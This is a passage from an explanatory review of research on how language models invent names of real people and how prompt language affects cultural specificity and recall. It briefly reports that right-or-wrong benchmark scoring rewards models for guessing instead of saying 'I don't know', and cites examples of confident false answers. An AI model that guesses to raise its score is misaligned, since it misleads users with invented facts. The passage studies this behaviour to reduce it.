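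GPT-4o-mini picked out the items in each text, and software linked them to Wikidata, a public database that assigns one identifier to each item in all languages. "Peking duck" and 北京烤鸭 therefore count as the same dish, and the researchers could compare languages without translating the texts. They calculated four measures:

- Granularity is the share of items that are specific, such as a book title instead of a genre.
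- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Cultural specificity is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt.
- Consensus is the overlap between two languages, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of items mentioned in each.

Suppose three English texts about an American reader mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once. Diversity is 2, and specificity is 1 because both books are American. If three German texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*, diversity is 3 and specificity is two-thirds. One of the four books appears in both languages, so consensus is 0.25.

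Average consensus in the study was lower still, between 0.11 and 0.21 depending on the model. The prompting language therefore had a large effect on which items a model mentioned. Models mentioned somewhat more different items in a country's own language, an average of 26.5 compared with 23.6 in other languages, although there were many exceptions. Texts in English could be extremely repetitive. In one set of 500 about an American reader, 499 mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*, much as a model writing fiction reuses a default name.

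Zhao and colleagues report that stating the country raised specificity most when the prompt was in English, for nearly all countries and models, and conclude that English prompts bring out cultural knowledge more effectively. But the gain also depends on the starting point. Without any cue, a Turkish prompt already produced some Turkish items and an English prompt produced none, so English had more room to improve. Adding the gain to the starting point gives the final level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results in per cent are as follows.

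| Country | Own language, no cue | Own language, country stated | English, no cue | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Japan | 9 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Turkey | 6 | 18 | 0 | 13 |
| Germany | 3 | 15 | 0 | 13 |
| India | 4 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| South Korea | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |

For this model, English ends up ahead of the local language for China, India and South Korea, level for Japan, and behind for Turkey and Germany. The local language clearly helps when the prompt contains no other cue, but neither language has a consistent lead once the prompt names the country. Every prompt in the Chinese-names experiment also included a cue, and Chinese still had an advantage, but that experiment measured whether the people existed rather than whether a dish was typical.

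None of the four measures can detect an invented item. If a model makes up a Chinese novel, the software finds no entry in Wikidata and leaves the title out of the calculation. It also leaves out a real regional dish that has no entry. A model that mentions many invented novels in its stories could therefore score as well as one that mentions only real ones.

### Generic items and invented ones

In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) found only one usable Haitian dish and five music genres in Wikidata. Four native speakers therefore helped them compile lists of dishes, bands, music genres, festivals, political figures, authors and places. They then asked two models from the French company Mistral to fill gaps in Haitian Creole sentences, such as one about the dish that every Haitian household cooks on 1 January. Each model filled each gap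 ten times, and an answer counted as Haitian if it exactly matched an entry on the relevant list.

The medium-sized model gave Haitian answers more often than the large one, especially for food, authors and bands, but the large model's Haitian answers were generally more varied. The medium-sized model did worst on festivals and places.

Many of the unmatched answers were real things. *Diri kole* is a particular Haitian dish of rice and beans, but the models sometimes wrote *diri ak pwa*, which just means "rice and beans", or *diri*, "rice". They gave Port-au-Prince and Jacmel their French names instead of the Creole Potoprens and Jakmel. They spelled one dish *griyo*, *griot* and *grio*, and called François Duvalier, the former president, "Papa Doc". Some failures came from the grammar of the sentence. In Creole, "I go to" can be followed by a companion as well as a place, so one answer was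 "with my mom".

An answer such as "rice" is a different failure from an invented name. Haitians do eat rice, so the answer is not false, but it tells the reader nothing particular to Haitian cooking. An invented dish sounds local and informative but misleads the reader. Fact-checking would catch only the invented dish, while a measure of granularity would penalise "rice" and might reward the invented dish for being specific.

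Reducing one of the two failures can also increase the other. A model with unreliable information about Haitian dishes can give a safe answer like "rice and beans", or a specific name that may be invented. If developers train it to sound more local without improving its accuracy, invented names may replace the generic answers. Wang and colleagues removed the safe option by asking for ten names, since no generic answer can replace a singer's name.

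Clervilsson and Guo's scores do not show how often models invent names, since an unmatched answer could be invented, foreign, generic, misspelt or simply missing from the list. They acknowledge that the lists are incomplete and that small decisions about spelling and wording can change the scores substantially. Native speakers would have to sort the unmatched answers by type to measure invention, as with the rejected Chinese names.

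The study also had the medium model write stories about characters with Haitian or French names. The model more often described the Haitian characters as hardworking and resilient, and the French characters as independent, calm and methodical. The researchers supplied the names, so the stories are evidence of stereotypes but not of which names the model would have chosen.

Clervilsson and Guo compared answers about Haiti in Creole with answers about France in French, and the French ones were generally more specific and more varied. The study cannot show whether prompting in Creole helps or hurts, because language and culture changed together, and because native speakers compiled most of the Haitian entries while ChatGPT produced the French lists of food and bands. The French place names suggest that the model learnt much of its Haitian geography from French text, so for some Haitian subjects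 a French prompt might produce more real names than a Creole one.

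## Why a model supplies an ordinary name, and why the language matters

Benchmarks and audits record the names a model gives, but not how it produces them. To invent a singer, a model has to fail to recall a real one, continue the list instead of stopping, and write something that looks like a name. Researchers have measured each of these behaviours, mostly in tasks other than listing people, so it is an inference that the three together produce invented Chinese singers.

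### Failing to recall a real person

A model runs out of real singers to name if its weights encode too few of them, or if the prompt does not lead it to recall the ones they do encode. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found both problems. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts in its benchmark, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them when answering directly. Reasoning before answering cut this to 11 or 12 per cent. Small models more often had not encoded the facts at all. Gemma 3 1B was missing 85 per cent of them, and Gemma 3 27B was missing 23 per cent.

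Text usually gives a person's name before their profession. A request for singers reverses that order, and models have more trouble with such questions. These failures have been measured only for the facts in the benchmark. For local singers, it is unknown how often the model never learned a name and how often it stored the name but fails to recall it. Names it never learned are probably more common for local singers, because so few documents mention them.

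### Guessing instead of stopping

A model that cannot recall an eighth singer tends to guess a name rather than stop at seven. In 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, set out why models guess. Their argument covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and the later training and testing that turn it into an assistant.

A model that imitates text well must leave some probability for statements it has not seen. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing says that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. Kalai and his colleagues extend this idea to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

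The same reasoning seems to fit singers. Suppose a fifth of the mentions of singers in a text collection refer to people who appear only once. Then about a fifth of the mentions in further text would refer to singers who had not appeared before, and a model that reproduced this pattern would give about a fifth of its probability to unfamiliar names. It would have learnt what a Chinese name looks like, but not which unfamiliar names belong to singers, so most of the unfamiliar names it produced would be invented.

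The paper's more general result links writing to an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones:

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here m is the error rate of a classifier that uses the model's probabilities to decide which statements are valid, in a test with equal shares of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that look plausible, and δ is small if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If m is 10 per cent and the other two terms are negligible, at least 20 per cent of what the model writes is wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny for Chinese singers. A hundred surnames and two-character given names drawn from a thousand characters make 100 million possible names, and hardly any of them belong to a singer.

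This result covers only pretrained models, and it doesn't mean that invented names are inevitable. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never invent a name. Later training could teach a language model to decline too, but the way most tests are scored discourages this. When answers are marked right or wrong, "I don't know" always scores zero, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. The OpenAI team examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

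In a list, the incentive to guess applies to every empty place. Suppose a model recalls seven singers and each further guess has a 2 per cent chance of matching a real one. If a test simply counts correct names, three guesses raise the expected score from 7 to 7.06. If the test also deducts a point for every false name, they lower it to 4.12. The Chinese experiment asked for exactly ten names, which adds to the pressure to guess because a list of seven breaks the instruction even if every name is correct. IFEval, one of the nine benchmarks, uses software to check whether responses follow their instructions, and a list that was too short would fail a check of that kind.

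As a matter of arithmetic, guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but it is an inference that such scores have taught today's models to guess, since the 2025 paper includes no experiment that trained the same model under two marking schemes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) restated the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Guessing itself is easy to observe. In the 2025 paper, the team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

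### Filling the gap with a likely name

If no particular singer stands out when a model starts the next name on its list, it presumably writes one of the names it tends to use in similar contexts.

Those tendencies can be strong. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to make up experts, using 30 prompts in each set. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, used the name "Elena Vasquez" in 66 per cent of its answers about a single expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93 per cent. With so few answers, the 95 per cent interval for the Claude figure runs from about 49 to 81 per cent, but even the lower end would be very high for one name.

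Later versions of Claude used "Elena Vasquez" less, though the decline was uneven. In the Sonnet line the share fell to 6 per cent in version 4.5 and stayed there in 4.6. In the Opus line it was 30 per cent in version 4, then 16, 30, 23 and 10 per cent in the next four versions tested. Brzozowski and Chung take the decline as evidence that the developer actively suppressed the name, but an ordinary change in training data could also have produced these figures.

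Certain names also tend to appear together. When the prompt asked for two experts, Claude Sonnet 4 gave "Elena Vasquez" in 60 per cent of its answers, "Marcus Chen" in 30 per cent, and both in 23 per cent. If the two names were independent, both would appear in 18 per cent, so the excess for this version is only one or two answers out of 30. But the pair appeared more often than independence would predict in eight of the nine Claude versions, so the association is probably real. If factual lists show a similar association, one invented name in a list makes certain others more likely.

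All of these prompts asked for fictional people, with wording such as "Invent a fictional neuroscientist for a short story", so an invented person was the right answer. Extending the finding to factual questions is therefore an inference, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a recurring pairing of a character called Elias with a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the later training data of a single open model. A habit learnt from stories may not carry over to a list of real people. But when Barolo and colleagues asked Mixtral for ten early-career physicists in their audit, it gave the same ten every time, and eight of them were not in the records. That looks like a default list given in answer to a factual question, although a model set to choose its most likely tokens would repeat itself anyway.

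Researchers could test this directly by repeatedly asking one model for ten real Chinese opera singers and for ten fictional ones, then checking whether the unverifiable names on the factual lists are also the most common names on the fictional lists.

### Default names in other languages

Default names change with the language of the story. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* compared stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. For each pair of languages, it compared the lists of the 50 most frequent names and divided the number of shared names by the number of distinct names across both lists. The average was 0.094, or about nine shared names out of 50. "Elara" was an exception, ranking in the top two in all four languages.

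The names that models used most were mostly not the most common names in real life. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' top five names was among the top five in the civil register. In French, "Leo" led both lists, but it accounted for 16.6 per cent of the models' characters and 0.7 per cent of births. Another study of stories, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), found "Elias" in 26.5 per cent of nearly 20,000 texts, "Mara" in 16.7 per cent and "Elara" in 13.1 per cent. The name a model is most likely to choose can therefore be uncommon among people, so an invented Chinese singer will not necessarily have a common name like Zhang Wei.

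None of these studies covers Chinese. If models have default Chinese names, these may differ between Chinese and English prompts, as the European defaults differ between languages. This could affect a count of valid names even if the model invented names equally often in both languages, because only some defaults would match a real singer by accident.

Default names can also appear in published sources as if they belonged to real people. On Zenodo, a public research repository, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 papers attributed to nonexistent journals. "Elena Vasquez" was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. A Spanish-language website about volcanoes lists Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as its experts. An evaluator who searched for a volcanologist called Elena Vasquez would find that page and might conclude that she exists, and a future model trained on such pages might present her as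 a real person.

### Recognising a name is not the same as recalling one

Models have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and one might expect these to prevent invention. Anthropic found that a familiar name switches off a default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In related earlier work on smaller models, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at any moment.

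The team collected basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some components were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a component for known items, while "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown items.

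Changing these components changed the answers. When the researchers strengthened a component for unknown items, Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the component for known items, the model made up details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, although it had originally declined to answer that question. Facts about a person normally reach the answer through the attention that later parts of the model give to the name, and the signals for unknown items reduced that attention.

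In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether such signals depend on the language of the question. Brzezinka trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity at the end of a Polish question, just before the answer. The classifier learnt to tell well-known Polish people and places from fabricated ones. When Brzezinka applied it to English questions about the same names ("Who is ...?" instead of "Kim jest ...?"), it kept 96 to 101 per cent of its performance in six models.

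The familiarity signal carries over between languages almost completely in the four models of the Polish Bielik family, but much less reliably in two Gemma 4 models. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen real name a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen fabricated one. On names that were not in the classifier's training data, the Bielik models kept 98 to 100 per cent of their within-language AUROC, and the Gemma models kept 74 to 93 per cent. These percentages look better than they are because guessing already scores 0.5. If the within-language AUROC were 0.98, then 74 per cent of it would be about 0.73, roughly halfway between guessing and perfect separation.

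Switching to English did not strengthen the signal in Gemma. Brzezinka concludes that the obstacle is the model's limited familiarity with the Polish names, not the Polish question around them. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation between a model's familiarity with a person and that person's popularity on the Polish Wikipedia from 0.19 to 0.36 in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral NeMo.

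A familiarity signal does not ensure that a model abstains. The internal activity of Qwen3 14B distinguished real Polish names from fabricated ones, but the model still answered questions about little-known people with confident false statements. Even for the most popular tenth of the names, only 16 per cent of its answers were correct. In Gemma 4 12B, the one model that did refuse, adjusting the strength of a single pattern of internal activity in one direction raised refusals about well-known people from 24 to 100 per cent, and adjusting it in the other reduced refusals about unknown people from 73 per cent to zero. Recognition and the decision to answer are therefore at least partly separate, and training can produce a model that has the signal but does not act on it.

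In all of these experiments, the user supplied the name. When a model lists singers itself, a signal that a name is unfamiliar can arise only after the model has written all or most of the name. These studies don't show whether models then react by stopping the list or adding a warning.

### One person under several spellings

Unlike the Polish names, which stayed the same when the question changed to English, Chinese names change. The singer 周杰伦 is Zhou Jielun in pinyin, and English speakers know him as Jay Chou. The three forms share hardly any tokens, so a model has to learn from the surrounding text that they refer to one man. Otherwise, when a question uses the English name, the model may fail to recall a fact it learnt from text that used the Chinese characters.

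The choice of script matters even within Chinese. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) compared the simplified characters used in mainland China with the traditional ones used in Taiwan, and found that most models split the same personal name into more tokens when it was in traditional characters.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, measured how much recall depends on connecting the different forms of a name. They tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Each fact links two names, such as France and Paris. For every pair of languages, they checked whether the model answered correctly about the fact in both, and separately whether it could translate the names. They counted the names as matched if the model translated either one correctly in either direction.

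When models failed to connect the two languages' forms of a name, they recalled fewer than 10 per cent of the facts correctly in both languages. Across pairs of languages, how well models translated the name in the question also correlated strongly, at above 0.7, with how consistent their answers were.

Unmatched names nevertheless explain few of the failures in models trained on many languages. Gemma 3 12B failed to answer correctly in both languages in about 127,000 of the 356,000 cases, but its names were unmatched in only about 1,000, so at most about 1 per cent of its failures involve an unmatched name. For OLMo 2 13B, a model trained mainly on English, the share is about 15 per cent. These failures include facts the model did not know in either language. The test is also lenient, because a name counts as matched if one of four translations succeeds, and the facts are well known. The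 names of local singers would probably be unmatched much more often.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence that the form of a name matters. They added the English name in brackets to questions in other languages, as in "フランス (France)" in a Japanese question. Average accuracy rose from 71 to 76 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 43 to 56 per cent for OLMo 2 13B. The gains were largest in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. The weights had not changed, so the models already stored some facts that they had failed to retrieve from the original spelling alone.

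That result is the opposite of the one from the experiment on Chinese names, because here an English element helped. The two results are compatible if the best form of a name is the one under which the model learnt most about the person or place. That form is usually English for France and probably Chinese for a Sichuan opera singer.

### The same fact found in one language and missed in another

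A model that can state a fact correctly in one language often gets it wrong in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, put 783 difficult questions to two models, in 12 to 42 languages depending on the question. GLM-4.5-Air answered 482 of the questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and only nine correctly in every language. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 419 and six. Each model answered the remaining questions wrongly in every language tested.

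Both are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers compared the experts that were active when a model answered a question correctly with those active when it got the same question wrong in another language. For each question, this gave them a short list of experts that seemed to matter for that particular fact.

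They then switched off those experts, about 20 of roughly 6,000, and asked again. GLM-4.5-Air lost 48.0 per cent of the answers it had got right before, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 35.5 per cent. When the same number of experts were switched off at random, the models lost 5.0 and 4.4 per cent. Retrieving a fact thus depends on a small set of components, and a question in one language may activate them when its translation does not. The experts might store the fact or only carry out a step in retrieving it, and the experiment doesn't show which. Making the router more likely to select them in the other languages did not by itself improve the answers.

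Rewording a question in English can also change whether a model succeeds. Given 11 English versions of each of 250 questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B had mixed results on 125 questions, compared with 139 when the questions were translated into 31 languages. The difference was much larger for GLM-4.5-Air, which had mixed results on 76 questions with the English versions and 158 with the translations. Some of the apparent effect of language may therefore come from wording. The Chinese and English prompts in the names experiment differed in wording as well as language, as any translation does.

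*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), another large test, has multiple-choice questions on 58,807 facts, each in the same 12 languages. Before any extra training, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 54.2 per cent of the questions correctly in the nine languages with plenty of text online and 42.3 per cent in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. For 5.3 per cent of the facts, it answered correctly in every one of the 12 languages. For OLMo 2 7B, the three figures were 46.7, 37.5 and 1.7 per cent.

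The team then compared four ways of training the models further, and none was best on every measure. One rewarded correct answers and gave a bonus when the model was right in all 12 languages. It raised Qwen's accuracy from 47.7 to 57.1 per cent on a second test, which covered different facts and required the model to write its own answers. In ten languages not used in the training, accuracy rose from 35.8 to 44.0 per cent. The researchers had removed overlapping facts from the second test, so the training cannot simply have taught Qwen the answers. More probably, it made facts already in the weights easier to recall.

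Another method made Qwen's multiple-choice answers more consistent across languages than any other method did, but barely changed Qwen's written answers. A model that more reliably chooses the right name from four options evidently may still fail to produce it when no options are given.

### Three explanations of the gain from Chinese prompts

In the names experiment, a Chinese prompt could have raised the share of valid names in at least three ways. It may have made stored facts about singers easier to retrieve. It may have steered the model towards people who are well documented in Chinese text. Or names may be easier for the model to produce in the script in which it learnt them.

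Tests of individual facts support easier recall more than the other explanations. Strong models answered questions that depend on regional knowledge more accurately in the questions' original language. Steering towards local people cannot explain this, because multiple-choice questions fix the options. The work on experts and on the spelling of names shows how such a difference can arise inside a model.

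The main evidence against it comes from Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models what they knew about thousands of people, programs and other named things. They counted a name as recognised if the model gave at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the question. When they repeated the test in Chinese for 240 of the names, no group's average recognition rate moved by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier version, Chinese prompts had a sizeable advantage on Chinese names only because the answers were longer and so collected more points.

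Their test gave the model a name and asked for a fact, whereas listing singers requires the model to produce the names. A model may answer questions about a singer equally well in both languages and still name her only when the request is in Chinese. Li and Shi also mention an exception to their result, a gain of up to about 0.14 from Chinese prompts for little-known Chinese holders of medals and fellowships, who resemble obscure singers more closely than anyone else in the test. That gain is hard to reconcile with the limit of 0.04 unless it refers to part of a group.

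Steering is consistent with what models do when they choose freely. GPT-4o named Taylor Swift in English and Jay Chou in Chinese, though it could surely have named either in both languages. An English prompt with a Chinese cue may lead a model to draw on English text about China, which mentions fewer Chinese singers than Chinese text does but has many ordinary Chinese names in stories, textbooks and examples. The model would then run out of real singers sooner and have many ordinary names to use instead. For the names experiment, this is speculation. If steering were the whole explanation, a detailed Chinese persona in English should have removed most of the gap, but 11.4 of the original 14.3 points remained, though with samples of 105 names the experiment could not have detected a moderate reduction.

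The script of the answer seems the least likely to account for most of the gain. Converting characters to pinyin follows regular rules, and a mistake would usually misspell a real singer's name rather than produce an unknown one. Singers with an English stage name are harder, since a model that recalls 周杰伦 has to produce "Jay Chou" rather than "Zhou Jielun", but evaluators could probably find him under either name. The script of the question can affect recall, as the experiment with "フランス (France)" showed, but a request for singers contains no singer's name to match.

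Small changes to the experiment would help to separate the three.

| Change | If Chinese makes recall easier | If Chinese steers towards local text | If names are easier to give in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in English for names in Chinese characters | Most of the gap remains | Most of the gap remains | The gap shrinks |
| Ask in English for people known mainly in China | Most of the gap remains | The gap shrinks | Most of the gap remains |
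| Take real singers named only in Chinese, and ask about each in English with the name in characters | The model often fails | The model usually succeeds | The model usually succeeds |

The predictions partly overlap. For example, writing Chinese characters in an English answer could steer a model towards Chinese text, so a smaller gap in the first test would not prove that script was the cause. The third test is the most informative because it keeps the singers the same and does not let the model choose whom to name. On present evidence, easier recall and steering probably both contribute. Steering should matter more for famous singers, because strong models can recall them in either language.

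## Ways to reduce invented names

Prompting in Chinese requires a user who knows Chinese or a translation program. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tests a way around this, in which the user asks in any language and tells the model to work through the question in another. The study measured correct answers to single factual questions, so its results concern recall. Nobody appears to have tried the method on lists of names.

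### Two tests of recall across languages

They used two existing tests. The first, *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), covers facts that are well known in one language and hardly recorded in others. Its questions are based on a sample of Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. A Google model wrote the questions, and people checked them and their translations. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

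These facts are similar to the region-embedded facts in INCLUDE-2.0, although a missing Wikipedia article is only a rough sign that a language has little text on a subject. Models often failed to transfer these facts between languages. When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in its source language, it also answered correctly in the other languages 65 per cent of the time. It did best between languages with the same script, which suggests that facts learned in Chinese may transfer less well to answers in English.

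The second test, CLIKE, covers more widely recorded facts. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) turned about 35,000 Wikidata facts into unfinished sentences, such as "Bach was born in the city of", for a model to complete in 13 languages. They kept any fact whose names were available in at least eight of the languages, although Diskind and colleagues describe the facts as represented in all of them. The 2026 study's sample had about 2,000 entities and 18,000 questions, or nine languages per entity.

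Ifergan and colleagues also found a good reason to try more than one language. On average, the older models they tested got 42.5 per cent of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6 per cent in their best language. Some of that difference must be luck, since testing in 13 languages gives a model more chances to guess correctly.

### One question, four routes

A question from ECLeKTic asks, in Italian, where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. Stiglitz is Argentine, and the correct answer is the National University of La Plata. Diskind and colleagues compared these ways of asking:

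- **Direct answer.** The model answers in Italian straight away.
- **Reasoning in the question's language.** The prompt tells the model to think about the question in Italian first.
- **Going through English.** The model translates the question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. By this route it answered "the University of Buenos Aires".
- **Origin-aware choice.** The prompt warns that the knowledge may not be in English or another popular language. The model works out where the fact probably comes from, picks a language, reasons in it and translates the answer back. Here it noticed the Spanish name, switched to Spanish and answered "La Plata".

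All the instructions were in Italian, so the user would not have needed any Spanish. Buenos Aires is the natural guess for an Argentine lawyer, much as an ordinary Chinese name is a plausible guess for a singer. The researchers picked this example from cases where English had failed and the chosen language had succeeded, so only the table shows how often the method works.

| Route | Gain on CLIKE (points) | Gain on ECLeKTic (points) | Correct on ECLeKTic | Correct on ECLeKTic, questions in English only |
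|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | – | 38.4% | 44.5% |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 7 | 6 | 44.6% | 49.2% |
| Going through English | 12 | 9 | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Origin-aware choice | 16 | 15 | 53.1% | 56.2% |

Reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts in any language, so a comparison with direct answers alone could not show that the change of language mattered. The second route serves as a control, since the model reasons but stays in the question's language. Origin-aware choice scored 9 points higher than this control on both tests, with about the same amount of computation.

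The control is imperfect because it only tells the model to think first, while the origin-aware prompt also tells it to consider where the fact comes from and to reason step by step. A stricter control would have the model consider the origin but still reason in Italian. However, the English route contains no instruction to reason, and it still beat reasoning in the question's language. When the question was already in English, that route did no better than a direct answer. Both results suggest that much of the improvement comes from the language.

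The last column matters most to somebody asking about China in English. Their share of correct answers would rise from 44.5 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 49.2 per cent for reasoning in English. With 384 questions, the 7-point difference between 56.2 and 49.2 per cent is close to what chance could produce.

Origin-aware choice scored 2.1 points higher on ECLeKTic than a version in which the researchers told the model the source language, which scored 51.0 per cent. Diskind and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the origin helps the model more than being told the source language. This may be true, but the lead is only about twice its standard error even if all 4,608 answers were independent, and they come from only 384 different questions. It is safer to conclude that the model chose languages about as well as the researchers could have chosen for it.

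Some of the gain may have come from questions the model would otherwise have declined to answer, rather than ones it would have answered falsely. In another example from the paper, the model was asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district. Going through English, it misread the name as "Prikon" and said it could find no information, but going through Spanish, it named the company. "No information" and "Buenos Aires" are equally wrong when measured by accuracy, though only the false answer would mislead anybody.

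Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models under test, also judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found them all correct. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is far too low to explain a gain of 15 points but could affect a lead of two.

### Choosing among several answers

A user can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Diskind and colleagues generated about a dozen answers to each ECLeKTic question, then had a model read them all and pick one.

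| How the model produced the answers | At least one answer correct | Final choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the question's language each time | 71.6% | 50.6% |
| Using each of a fixed set of languages | 79.3% | 54.0% |
| Choosing a language by origin each time | 81.7% | 59.3% |

The correct answer was usually among those the model generated, but the model often failed to select it. The first column makes the method look slightly better than it is, because repeated attempts in one language already produced a correct answer for 71.6 per cent of questions. Adding other languages raised that by 8 to 10 percentage points.

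Choosing an answer by majority vote can fail on local facts. Suppose eight of 13 answers put Stiglitz at Buenos Aires, three at La Plata and two elsewhere. If the La Plata answers are right because only answers that went through Spanish drew on text about him, the vote still picks Buenos Aires. The researchers therefore wrote a second set of instructions, warning the model that the majority might be wrong and that some languages might have better information. With the fixed set of languages, this scored 54.0 per cent on ECLeKTic, against 53.4 for a majority vote. On CLIKE the majority vote was very slightly ahead. The direction of both results makes sense, but the differences are too small to rely on.

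The problem would be worse with lists of singers, where keeping only the names that appear on most of the lists would retain Jay Chou but might drop a real Sichuan opera singer. An invented name can also recur, as happened with Mixtral's list of early-career physicists, so counting repeats is a poor substitute for looking a name up.

### Permission to give fewer names

The easiest way to reduce invented names in any language is to stop requiring a fixed number. "Name up to ten Chinese opera singers, and leave out anyone you are unsure about" lets a model stop at six without breaking an instruction. *PhantomFill* (2026), a study with more than 4,500 trials, found that models invent an answer when a form requires one, and a request for exactly ten names is similar to a form with ten required fields.

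*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models keep naming new people in a profession for 100 rounds. For Qwen 2.5, 71 per cent of the names were invalid for the profession. Across all the models, over 90 per cent of the invalid names were missing from the study's Wikipedia reference sets. Some of these may have belonged to real but obscure people, though the researchers list invented people among the common failures.

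The models seldom stopped on their own. They repeated someone already named in 17 per cent of rounds and named no one in 5 per cent, and such rounds became much more common later on. A user can treat the first repeated name as a sign that the model is running out, and stop asking. The absence of repeats is less informative, because a model can keep inventing new names indefinitely.

A model given this permission may become too cautious and leave out real singers it could have named. The approach also depends on the model's ability to tell which names it is unsure about. The evidence on familiarity signals suggests that models may have this ability, but they do not always act on those signals. A refusal is also not a reliable sign that a model doesn't know the answer. In LLMScholarBench, an audit of physicist lists, Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that models often refused a request and then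 answered it on the next attempt.

### Checking each name

Telling a model to be accurate does not guarantee that the people it names are real. Every prompt in LLMScholarBench told the model to verify that each scientist met the criteria, to explain how, and to "ensure accuracy and completeness", yet the models still listed people whom the researchers could not find. The audit had no prompts without these instructions for comparison, so the instructions may still have helped.

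An outside check can do more than a change of language. Suppose a model gives 100 Chinese names in answer to English prompts, and 73 are real, in line with the validity rate for the basic cue. If a checker rejects a tenth of the real names and accepts a fifth of the invented ones, about 66 real names and 5 invented ones remain, so 92 per cent of those are real. With Chinese prompts and no check, about 88 per cent of the names were real.

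Doing both is better still, because a better prompt supplies more real names and checking removes invented ones. If 88 of the 100 names are real to begin with, the same checker leaves about 79 real names and 2 invented ones.

The check has to confirm that the named person works in that profession, not just that somebody called Zhang Wei exists. Asking the model for another detail, such as a recording or an opera company, gives the checker more to search for. That detail needs checking too, since Llama 3 8B gave mismatched article identifiers.

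### Retrieval

In retrieval, software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Goldman and colleagues showed how much this can help by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of assistance with the ECLeKTic questions. They counted a success only if the model was right in both the source language and the language of the question.

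| What the prompt added | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% |
| The title of the source article as well | 47.4% |
| The text of the article, in its original language | 94.3% |

The model lacked access to the fact, but when given an article in one language, it could answer in another with little difficulty. However, the 94.3 per cent is close to a best case because the researchers had already found the right article. A search for Sichuan opera singers may return an English page that mentions two of them, or no useful page at all.

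Results from a real search tool are more modest. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with web search on their requests for physicists, and the share of real names held steady or rose slightly. About 90 per cent of Gemini's names were already real without search, which left little room for improvement. The reference records also end in 2020, so a model that found a newer physicist online would have got no credit.

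With search, Flash returned fewer usable lists for every type of request, and both models' lists became less varied by gender and ethnicity, probably in part because searches lead to people who are already prominent. But when the request made no sense, such as one for physicists resembling a politician, Pro refused more often with search.

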